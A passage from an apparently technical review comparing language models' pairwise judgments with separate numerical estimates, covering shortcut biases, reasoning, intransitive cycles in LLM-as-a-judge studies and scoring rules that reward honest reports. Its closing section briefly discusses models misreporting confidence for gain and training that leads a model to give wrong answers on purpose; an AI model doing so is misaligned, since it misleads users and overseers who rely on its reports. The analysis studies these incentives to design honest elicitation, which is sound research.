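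Shortcuts often give the right answer, which makes them hard to distinguish from knowledge. The more famous of two countries had the larger population in 68% of pairs. Among chemical elements, the more famous one had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because familiar elements such as hydrogen and carbon are light. To separate shortcuts from knowledge, the researchers drew a balanced subset in which each shortcut favored the right answer exactly half of the time, independently of the others. They then divided the model's accuracy when a shortcut favored the right answer by its accuracy when the shortcut favored the wrong one, so a ratio of 1 means the shortcut had no effect.

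Position had a larger effect than fame or word association for every model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio for position was almost 2. A model would have a ratio of 2 if it were right 70% of the time with the larger item in its preferred position and 35% of the time otherwise. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Lehmann and colleagues computed the same ratio for the model's own estimates, comparing pairs that the estimates ordered correctly with pairs that they didn't. This ratio reached about 1.5 for the largest models, but for most of the small and mid-sized ones it was lower than the ratio for position.

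A simple statistical model that used only the three shortcuts correctly predicted 59% of Llama 3.2 1B's choices and 60% of OLMo2-1B's. The estimates predicted these 1-billion-parameter models' choices less well, so the models contradicted their own estimates in more than 40% of comparisons. For the models with 24 and 32 billion parameters, the shortcuts predicted 64% to 65% of choices and the estimates did better, so choices and estimates conflicted in less than about 36% of comparisons.

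The larger models were also better at choosing when to rely on their estimates. Lehmann and colleagues looked at choices where the estimates and the shortcuts led to different answers. In the models with 32 billion parameters, the two estimates were about 0.79 standard deviations further apart when the model followed them than when it followed the shortcuts. In the smallest models the difference was only about 0.04. Following estimates that are far apart is sensible because a rough estimate is enough to tell a 300-kilometer river from a 3,000-kilometer one, but is of little use when the two lengths are close. The larger models were also more likely to follow the shortcuts when their estimates were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question.

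### The effect of reasoning

Letting three Qwen3 models reason before choosing raised the accuracy of their choices by 5 to 9 percentage points on average. The choices also agreed with the models' estimates more often, by almost as much. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the shortcuts lost nearly all their influence on the balanced subset, but position still strongly affected the smallest model.

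Agreement was not close to 100%, even though a reasoning model could recall both values and compare them. The written reasoning showed why. In many cases the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to support it. In others it recalled different figures from those it gave when asked directly. Qwen3-32B separately estimated Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686. When it reasoned about which was lower, it recalled about 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly picked Mount Davis. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 meters.

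When the models still followed the shortcuts against their own estimates after reasoning, they were right about half the time, more often than without reasoning. A user therefore has less reason to overrule a reasoning model's choice with its separate estimates. Lehmann and colleagues didn't test any model larger than 32 billion parameters, but the trends with size and reasoning suggest that current frontier models would contradict themselves less.

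Models show a similar conflict between scores and choices when they judge the quality of texts, but those are preference judgments.

### Unrelated items

The experiment in *Always Tell Me The Odds* used probabilities instead of physical quantities. Each sample consisted of a short description and a statement that might be true given the description. For example, a sample might describe a man playing guitar on a street corner and state that he is playing for money. People had already rated how probable each statement was, and the experiment kept only samples labelled as uncertain.

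Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models either gave a probability for each sample or judged which of two samples had the more probable statement. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, counted the pair as a draw if the model's choice changed, and used TrueSkill to combine the results. The table shows the rank correlation with the human ratings.

| | Direct probabilities | Comparisons |
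|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.687 | 0.642 |
| Second model | 0.741 | 0.699 |

Comparisons did slightly worse for both models, even though the draws removed the simplest kind of position bias. About 76% of the individual comparisons matched the human order. The paper attributes the loss to the noise of comparing unrelated passages. Part of it may also come from the conversion to scores, which divided each sample's estimated skill by its uncertainty. Two samples with the same estimated skill could therefore get different scores if one had been in fewer comparisons.

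In a further test, GPT-4o compared items more accurately and was more certain of its choices as the gap between the human ratings grew. This fits the entity results, although a larger gap also makes it easier to order the items correctly from separate numbers.

The same paper found comparisons useful as training data. It trained a model to give probabilities and added a penalty for getting known comparisons wrong:

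penalty = max(0, δ − (p_more − p_less)).

Here p_more and p_less are the model's probabilities for the more and less likely statements, and δ is the margin by which the first should exceed the second. With this penalty, the model gave the highest probability to the right continuation of a text on 95.7% of HellaSwag questions, up from 75.5%. On COPA, a test about causes and effects, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 89.3%. The training comparisons included HellaSwag but not COPA, so much of the HellaSwag gain may come from practice on the same kind of question. The correlation with human ratings on the original samples stayed at 0.812. The training comparisons came from datasets with known answers, so the results show that reliable comparisons help, but not whether the model's own comparisons would.

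*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* also compared unrelated items in its record-matching experiment, where each choice was between two proposed matches involving different people. In that experiment, a stronger model's stated confidence beat sorting by comparisons. The sorting method paired proposals with similar ratings in each round, so the later rounds consisted mostly of close calls, which are the hardest comparisons. The method's value depended on the alternative, and it gave large gains in another task where the alternative was a similarity score from text embeddings.

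### Closely matched items

Comparisons have done better when the two items share most of their details. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters keep verbal probabilities in a sensible order. The models rated each situation separately on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers described each situation by yes-or-no factors, which for a loan application might be a stable job, manageable debts and a good credit history. If one applicant has every advantage that another has and at least one more, the model should rate the first applicant's approval as at least as likely.

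The labels met this condition in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs, ranging from 80.8% for the smallest model on stock movements to 94.2% for the largest on commonsense questions. But the test is easy because equal labels pass. A model that answered "likely" every time would score 100%, and one that picked labels at random would score 57%. The researchers didn't repeat the test with numerical probabilities, so the results don't show that the order is preserved better with words than with numbers.

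Their second experiment did test comparative judgments against numerical ones. It used 500 pairs of conditions that both favored the same outcome, and human judges had marked which condition gave stronger support or whether the two were equal. For example, a glass full of ice supports "the drink will get colder" more strongly than a single small cube does. The score is macro F1, which calculates F1, a combination of precision and recall, for each type of answer (first stronger, second stronger, equal) and averages the three results. Random guessing gets 0.333.

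| Model | Separate probabilities | Direct comparison | Probabilities built from factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.346 | 0.522 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.370 | 0.519 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.387 | 0.481 | 0.693 |

The separate probabilities were hardly better than guesses, and comparisons clearly beat them for all three models. Even the smallest model's comparisons beat the probabilities GPT-5.2 gave after reasoning, which scored 0.402. The separate probabilities probably did poorly because both conditions make the outcome likely, so a model that uses only a few round numbers gives the outcome nearly the same probability under each.

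He and colleagues caution that the comparison method isn't directly comparable with the others because it is given both conditions at once. But that is also the main reason to use it. The results in the last column are a more serious challenge to using comparisons. They come from a method that uses the model's verbal labels to learn how each factor affects the outcome, then calculates a probability for each condition. This method did much better than comparisons for the two larger models, so a good way of combining separate judgments can recover differences that a model's directly stated probabilities miss.

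### Forecasting training runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can predict the results of training other language models. Developers track training by the loss, a measure of prediction error that should fall over time. The forecasting model sees a run's settings and the first 20% of its loss curve. It can then forecast each run's final loss separately or predict which of two runs will end with the lower loss.

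For the direct question, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models. The runs differed in learning rate, random seed and the length of the cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls. Half also had a code change that stopped part of the model from learning after step 150. The cooldown and the code change took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the visible curves didn't show which run would win.

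| Share of pairs ordered correctly | Code change, not described | Code change, described | Cooldown, code change not described | Cooldown, code change described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 100% | 24% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 100% | 77% | 73% |
| Picking the run that is ahead at 20% | 46% | 46% | 45% | 45% |

The 36 pairs behind the perfect scores all test the same fact, that the code change does harm, so always rejecting the changed run would also get all of them right. On the cooldown pairs, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol was right only 24% of the time without the description. That is well below chance, so its choices leaned toward the wrong cooldown length.

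The separate forecasts also improved with the description. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the code change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. When the researchers used its forecasts to pick one run, that run's final loss exceeded the best available by 0.027 with the description and by 0.082 without it. Most of the difference seems to have come from the description rather than the form of the question.

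Judging two items together had a clearer advantage in a second task in the paper. The models saw two complete curves from related runs and two sets of settings, and had to match each curve to its settings. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues instead derived the matches from the same models' forecasts, the results were near chance. This may be because a complete curve has many features that help identify its settings, such as noise from a high learning rate, and a forecast of a few future values leaves most of them out.

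Forecasts can still produce a good order in other settings. In groups of earlier runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate forecasts correctly ordered between 72% and 94% of the pairs whose final results clearly differed. One of the groups with 94% consisted of reinforcement learning runs, where the forecasts themselves were only slightly more accurate than repeating the last visible value. This is possible because an error that affects every run equally changes all the forecasts but not their order. (In that group the early leader also tended to finish at or near the top, which made the order easier to predict.)

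### Seeing items together without giving up numbers

A comparison differs from a separate rating in two ways. The model sees both items at once, and it doesn't have to give a number. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) provides some evidence on which of these differences matters. In its experiments, a model judged how plausible wrong answers to a question were, for example Shanghai and Shenzhen as the capital of China. The model rated the answers one at a time, compared them in pairs, or scored all the answers from 0 to 100 in a single reply.

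The researchers used the scores to predict how hard each question was. If only one wrong answer looks plausible, they expect the question to be easy, and if many do, they expect it to be hard. They measured this with entropy, which is highest when the scores are equal:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is an answer's share of the total plausibility. Four answers with shares of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.02, and four equal shares have an entropy of 2. The table shows how well the result separated questions that ten language models found easy from those they found hard. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference in the models' average accuracy divided by its standard deviation across models.

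| Dataset | One at a time | In pairs | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (several reasoning steps) | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| QASC (school science) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Scoring the whole list together worked best on all four datasets, and comparing in pairs beat separate ratings on only one. Showing the model the items together therefore helped even when it still gave numbers, and scoring the list took far fewer calls than comparing every pair.

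The table shows which method produced a more useful spread of scores, but Mozafari and colleagues didn't test whether any method put the answers in the right order. Entropy depends only on the set of scores, so swapping Shanghai's and Shenzhen's scores would leave it unchanged.

### When a comparison should beat two numbers

A simple calculation shows how similarity, gap size and shortcuts interact. Suppose the true values of two items are a distance g apart, and each separate number has an independent random error with standard deviation 1. As in Thurstone's model, the numbers give the right order with probability Φ(g/√2). A direct comparison has its own random error, with standard deviation τ, and a shortcut such as position may push the choice by an amount s. If the push helps half of the time and hurts the other half, the comparison is right with probability

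½Φ((g + s)/τ) + ½Φ((g − s)/τ).

When the items are unrelated, the model has to judge each one separately, so τ is likely to be about √2, the same as for two numbers. When they share most of their details, the model can focus on the difference, which might halve τ. The table uses these two values, with a push of 0 or 1.

| | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate numbers | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
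| Comparison, unrelated items, no shortcut | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Comparison, unrelated items, shortcut | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Comparison, similar items, no shortcut | 0.76 | 0.92 | >0.99 |
| Comparison, similar items, shortcut | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

In this calculation, comparing unrelated items is no better than using numbers, and a shortcut makes it worse. This is roughly what happened with rivers and cities, which have little in common besides the quantity in question. Comparisons have a clear advantage when the items are similar, as they did for the matched conditions in He and colleagues' experiment. But a shortcut can cancel that advantage when the gap is small, and comparisons still do better only when the gap is large. Asking in both orders removes bias from position, but not from fame or word association, which favor the same item in either order.

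The calculation assumes that the separate numbers are finely graded, but stated probabilities often aren't. This helps explain why own-answer comparisons beat directly stated confidence in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment even though the questions were unrelated, since the stated numbers were easy to improve on. In the experiments on questions about the world, comparisons or joint judgments also did better than separate numbers when those numbers gave an order close to chance, as with the matched conditions and the training curves. They did worse when the separate numbers were already informative, as with the entity estimates, the reasoning models' probabilities and GPT-5.2's confidence in its matches.

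## How often models' comparisons form cycles

Confidence scores cannot form a cycle if the model scores each answer only once. If A scores 0.9, B 0.8 and C 0.7, then A ranks above C, and this would hold even if the scores were random. A model that compares A with B, B with C and A with C makes three separate judgments, which can conflict. Scores are therefore more consistent than comparisons partly because the model judges each answer only once. Bradley-Terry scores computed from comparisons cannot form cycles either, because they also give each answer one fixed number.

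### A fair contest between numbers and choices

To compare the two methods fairly, we have to ask for fresh numbers as often as we ask for fresh choices. Suppose a model scores three answers from 1 to 9, and its scores vary from run to run:

| Answer | Possible scores, all equally likely | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 8 | 5 |
| B | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| C | 1, 5, 9 | 5 |

Each time a pair comes up, we ask for a new score for both answers and record which is higher. Of the nine possible score combinations for each pair, A beats B in five, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. More repetitions only make this cycle clearer. More commonly, each answer's scores vary around its own fixed value, with the same spread and shape for every answer. Comparing new scores each time is then equivalent to Thurstone's model of noisy comparisons, and produces cycles as often as equally noisy choices would.

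*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies ways of turning such scores into a choice between two texts. Models judged the quality of chatbot responses, and the researchers used the probability of every possible score instead of sampling one. Some of their rules first reduce each text to a single number, such as its most probable score or its average score, so they can't produce a cycle. Another rule uses the probability that a score drawn for one text would exceed a score drawn for the other, and it can produce a cycle, as in the table.

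These rules were about equally accurate. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, GPT-4o's average scores identified the better response 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the drawn-score rule. Averaging therefore removes the possibility of cycles with little or no loss of accuracy, at least for judgments of quality.

Fixed numbers have a different weakness because they often tie. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used only the most probable score from 1 to 9, GPT-4o tied 17% of the RewardBench pairs and Llama 3.1 8B tied 35%. The models did have information about these tied pairs, since their average scores were higher for the better response in 72% and 69% of them. Extending the scale to 99 points changed the tie rates to 20% and 24%, so a finer scale didn't solve the problem. Ties don't violate transitivity, so a model that gave every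 answer a 5 would be perfectly transitive even though its scores couldn't rank any answers. A fair comparison between pairwise choices and fixed numbers should therefore count both the cycles among the choices and the pairs that the numbers fail to order.

### Four sources of cycles

Position bias can produce a cycle even if the model's answers don't depend on the items. If a model always picks the first option and is asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Asking each question in both orders removes this kind of cycle.

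Sampling noise matters most when items are nearly tied. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, the model had a clear ranking on average but still produced a cycle in almost a quarter of single runs. Repeating the questions reduces this noise, and reading token probabilities avoids it. When Wasson and colleagues asked which of two acts was morally worse, they read token probabilities with the acts in both orders, so neither sampling noise nor a simple preference for the first option should cause cycles in data like theirs.

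A model may also produce a cycle by using different criteria for different comparisons. Within the city limits, Denver has more people than El Paso, and El Paso has more than Boston. But Boston's metropolitan area has more people than Denver's. A model that used city limits for the first two comparisons and metropolitan areas for the third would produce a cycle, even though each answer was correct under the criterion used. The remedy is to state the criterion in the prompt.

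The last kind of cycle is a stable contradiction, which persists when the experimenter repeats the questions, swaps the order and fixes the criterion. For example, a model might rely on a memorized false claim for one pair of rivers and on estimated lengths for the other pairs. Only this kind of cycle shows that the model's judgments conflict, but most published cycle rates combine it with the other three kinds.

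### Judgments of quality

Most counts of cycles come from research on how models judge other models' writing. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which of two responses better followed an instruction. They used 805 instructions and chose groups of three chatbots whose responses differed a lot or a little in average quality. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

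The main count of violations treated any average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and included contradictions involving ties, such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. A stricter count used no tie band, so it included essentially only true cycles.

| Quality of the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo: with ties | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo: with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles only |
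|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best one far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is more intransitive than GPT-4-Turbo, but this conclusion depends on counting ties. The percentages in the strict columns, which exclude ties, correspond to 43 cycles for GPT-4-Turbo and 42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, out of 3,220 triples each. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more near-ties. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three choices changed with the order of the responses, and averaging two opposite choices gives a probability close to 0.5.

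The tie band can also turn consistent judgments into violations. Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability 0.53, A over C with probability 0.52, and C over B with probability 0.51. A single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these numbers almost exactly. With the tie band, however, A beats B while both tie with C, which counts as a contradiction. Allowing ties also raises the rate at which a judge choosing at random would violate transitivity from 25% to 52%, because 14 of the 27 possible combinations of win, tie and loss among three items are inconsistent.

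GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo by another measure, the difference between each observed probability and the value the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two. This difference averaged about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices therefore fit a common scale less well, even though they formed no more cycles.

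The finding that close items cause more cycles is better supported. GPT-4-Turbo produced 2 cycles when the chatbots were far apart and 23 when all three were close, as one would expect if position bias and noise decide close calls. In the close group, 22 of the 23 cycles involved a choice that changed with the order. Instructions with such a choice produced a cycle 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's own criteria must also be intransitive because cycles remain when position has no effect. That is plausible, but the only evidence for it in this group is one cycle in 217 instructions.

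Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing made it less sensitive to position but raised the number of cycles in the close group from 23 to 47. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o reasoned before comparing two responses, the spread of its judgment on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.114 to 0.012 on one benchmark. The extra cycles may arise because written reasoning seems to turn a slight preference into an all-or-nothing choice, so the average over both orders contains less information about which response was slightly better.

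Averaging largely removes these cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 1,140 possible triples of 20 chatbots. A cycle appeared when they used only one call per pair, in a random order. Cycles are therefore less of a problem when comparisons are used to rank systems than when individual choices matter.

### When scores and choices disagree

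Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured transitivity and whether a judge's scores agreed with its choices. They used responses to 580 questions from two chatbot benchmarks, so the judge was again comparing quality. They counted a pair as a conflict if the response with the higher score didn't win the comparison, or if the scores tied but the comparison had a winner.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and scores from 1 to 5, 23.3% of pairs conflicted. Many of these conflicts could reflect the coarse scale, since two responses that both deserve a 4 may still differ slightly. The paper's remedies, which include a 100-point scale and probability-weighted average scores, reduced the rate only to 14.9%, so coarse scores can't explain all of the disagreement. Because the researchers balanced the data so that every score was equally common, the rate for ordinary responses could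 be different.

For transitivity, they counted the share of sets of four or five responses that contained at least one violation. The remedies reduced this share from 15.2% to 4.4% for the same judge. These figures look high next to the others in this section because a larger set contains more triples that could violate transitivity. A set of four contains four triples, so if 4% of triples violated transitivity independently, about 15% of the sets would contain a violation.

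Most of the violations involved ties, and the standard method had created some of them. It compares each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ, even if the judge strongly favors A in one order and barely favors B in the other. Wang, Song and colleagues instead added each outcome's probability (win, tie or loss) across both orders and chose the outcome with the largest total.

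Using that difference in strength can improve accuracy. In a similar test by Wang, Zhang and Choi, Llama 3.1 8B judged each pair in both orders. Combining its two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while combining the probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1%. Much of the apparent intransitivity in such experiments may therefore come from how the experimenter records the answers.

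### Judgments of risk and urgency

Pokharel and colleagues provide evidence closer to judgments of likelihood. They wanted to rank households by their need for housing, but their prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years if it received help now. Choosing between households therefore meant comparing how likely two events were, although the researchers didn't check the predictions against what happened. For emergency-room patients, they instead asked which patient was more urgent, which is a different kind of judgment.

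The table shows the share of triples that form a cycle, calculated from the reported coefficients of consistency. It also shows the rank correlation between the rankings from two runs, each based on a different random 40% of the pairs.

| Cases | Cycles: Llama | Cycles: DeepSeek | Cycles: Qwen | Agreement: Llama | Agreement: DeepSeek | Agreement: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people seeking housing | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
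| Families seeking housing | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

All of these cycle rates are far below the 25% that coin flips would produce, even though the models were small. The rates include cycles caused by position bias, because the researchers chose the order of each pair at random instead of averaging over both orders. Judgments of likelihood had about the same cycle rates as judgments of urgency.

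The table also shows a clear trade-off between transitivity and repeatability in only one of the three groups. Llama had the fewest cycles in all three. Qwen was much more repeatable than Llama for families, but the two models' repeatability differed by only 0.002 for young people and emergency patients.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the cycle rate stayed roughly constant as they added people to the list, although a Bradley-Terry model predicts a steep fall. Their version of the model places items at equal distances along a scale, so a list of 300 covers ten times the range of a list of 30. Nearly all cycles involve close neighbors, so the number of cycles grows in proportion to the list's length, while the number of triples grows with the cube of that length. In one of their simulations, about 4% of triples were circular with 30 items. With 300 items and the same spacing, the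 rate would be below 0.1%.

However, their experiment doesn't test this prediction. They varied the length of the list by drawing random subsets of the people they already had. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole list, so the expected cycle rate is the same at every size for any judge, including one that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Adding more people from the same population packs them closer together on the scale but doesn't extend its range. The constant rate is therefore not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, whether or not the items are equally spaced. A better test would check whether the cycles are concentrated among people with similar scores.

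### A test on facts and values

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared facts and values within one experiment. They tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four questions:

- Which of two US cities has the greater population?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?
- Which of two jokes is funnier?
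- Which of two people should a runaway car hit?

The questions about cities and isotopes are event comparisons with known answers, and the other two are preference judgments. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs, and the models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

The researchers first tested whether each model's choices could come from one ranking plus random noise. They calculated each item's average win rate, then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of winning from the gap between two items' averages. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowered the stronger item's chance of winning. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and compared them with the real choices.

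The measure was the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This shortfall was larger in the real choices than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task, and the excess remained in separate analyses of each prompt version and order.

This result rules out a single score per item with the same kind of noise for every pair, but it doesn't show that the choices form cycles. Suppose a model is asked which of two cities is larger. It picks Chicago over Boston 99% of the time, but it is less certain about Tulsa, so it picks Boston over Tulsa 60% of the time and Chicago over Tulsa 70% of the time. These choices fit the ranking Chicago, Boston, Tulsa, but they violate strong transitivity, which would require the model to pick Chicago over Tulsa at least 99% of the time.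 Greater uncertainty about some items could therefore explain part of the result, as could a position bias that is stronger for some pairs.

Some choices formed cycles. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These are value judgments, so no fact determines which of the three choices was wrong.

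### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in 1785. Suppose a model uses the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B a third of the time each. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

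Their mixture model gives each ranking k its own Bradley-Terry scores s, a weight w_k, and a rate a_k at which the model ignores the scores and flips a coin. The overall chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Σ w_k [a_k/2 + (1 − a_k) / (1 + e^−(s_A,k − s_B,k))].

The fitting procedure allows up to five rankings. The researchers summarize the result with an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ w_k ln w_k), where the w_k are the rankings' weights. This is 2 for two equally weighted rankings and 1.4 for two with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows these estimates and the excess shortfall from strong transitivity for cities, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the paper's checks on the fitting procedure.

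| Model | Cities: excess shortfall | Cities: rankings | Half-lives: rankings | Jokes: rankings | Car dilemmas: rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 4.86 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 2.43 |
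| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 3.03 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 2.81* |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 1.11 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 2.85 |

Some models seem to need several rankings for city populations, where only one can be right, while others need only one for jokes, so consistency does not divide cleanly between facts and values. The extra city rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st of the 50 cities, but two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no excess shortfall on the same task, so a model can come very close to consistency on familiar facts.

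The researchers also tested the mixture model by removing a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitting the model to the rest, and measuring its error on the removed pairs. The model usually predicted choices on these pairs as well as or better than a single set of Bradley-Terry scores, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. This is evidence that the extra rankings capture a real pattern in the choices rather than just noise.

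But a good fit doesn't show that several rankings exist inside the model. The number of rankings in the fitted mixture also doesn't follow the size of the violations. Gemma 4 31B failed the single-ranking test on all four tasks, yet the fitted mixture had only one ranking on three of them. It also had only one for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, despite an excess shortfall of 7.7 points. Something other than multiple rankings must be causing these violations.

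The estimates for cities are also hard to reconcile with the predictions. The paper reports little or no predictive gain on that task and attributes this to fits that were close to a single ranking, but four of the seven models had estimates above two rankings, including OLMo 3 7B at 4.86. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so estimates near the limit of five are especially uncertain.

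The main difficulty is that each call compared only one pair, so the data show how often each item beat each other item, but not whether choices about different pairs came from the same ranking. Many processes can produce the same table of probabilities. A model might use city limits for some pairs and metropolitan areas for others, or make errors that are correlated across related pairs, without ever using a complete ranking. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and say that the method can't distinguish these from correlated noise.

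A more direct test would be to ask for several comparisons in one call. If a model picks one ranking for each call, a call that puts Denver above Chicago should also tend to put Denver above Houston, and cycles within a call should be much rarer than cycles assembled from separate calls. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the model was just keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Inspecting the model's internal activity while it makes separate comparisons, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, would avoid that problem.

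## Whether comparisons are harder to game than numbers

A model can give a misleading order without producing a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that its comparisons are hard to game. "Gaming" covers several problems. Someone can shape the material to sway the model's judgment, for example by making a weak answer sound assertive. The model can misreport its confidence because it gains by doing so. Training can also reward confidence reports for looking accurate, and the model then learns whatever earns the reward, which may include giving wrong answers on purpose.

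### Paying for honest answers

One way to study misreporting is to ask which incentives make honest reporting the best strategy. For a language model, the incentive could be reward during training or points promised in the prompt.

We can score a comparison by giving the model one point if the event it picks as more likely occurs, and zero otherwise. Its expected score is then the probability it assigns to that event. If it assigns 0.60 to A and 0.35 to B, picking B instead of the honest answer, A, lowers its expected score by 0.25. If it assigned 0.58 to B, picking B would lower its expected score by only 0.02.

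The usual payment for a stated number is the quadratic score, −(q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the expected score of someone whose real probability is p:

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

If a model assigns a claim probability p but states q, its expected score is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on q, so stating q instead of p lowers the expected score by (q − p)². A model that assigns 0.60 has an expected score of −0.24 if it states 0.60 and −0.33 if it states 0.90, a difference of 0.09. Stating 0.62 lowers the expected score by only 0.0004.

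Both rewards give a model little reason to be careful about small differences, but the quadratic score gives it much less reason to get the order right. If the true probabilities differ by d, the model can reverse their order with the smallest loss by moving both numbers just past their midpoint. This lowers its expected reward by about d²/2, while giving the wrong comparison lowers it by d.

| Difference between the probabilities | Cost of the wrong comparison | Lowest cost of two numbers in the wrong order |
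|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

Even so, the incentive on close pairs is hard to learn from because each outcome is a noisy 0 or 1. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.58, it would take about 4,800 similar, independent pairs for the advantage of the honest choice to reach two standard errors. With 0.60 and 0.35, it would take about 30.

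*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) identifies the multiple-choice questions that people can be paid to answer honestly. The beliefs that go with each option must form one cell of a power diagram, which divides the space of possible beliefs into regions with straight boundaries. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) gives the example of asking whether sun, rain or snow is most likely. "Is A more likely than B?" also qualifies, because the boundary is the straight line where the two probabilities are equal. "Is A's probability between 0.4 and 0.6?" does not, because the beliefs for which "no" is the honest answer lie in two separate regions.

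The same theory allows a reward for honest ties. Suppose we want the model to answer "about equal" when the probabilities differ by less than 0.10. We can give it half a point for each of the two events that occurs, plus a bonus of 0.05. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.58, "about equal" has an expected score of 0.64, which beats the 0.60 from picking A. With 0.60 and 0.35, its expected score is only 0.525, so the model should pick A. This would encourage the model to use the tie option for close pairs, but lower its expected score if it used that option to avoid other questions.

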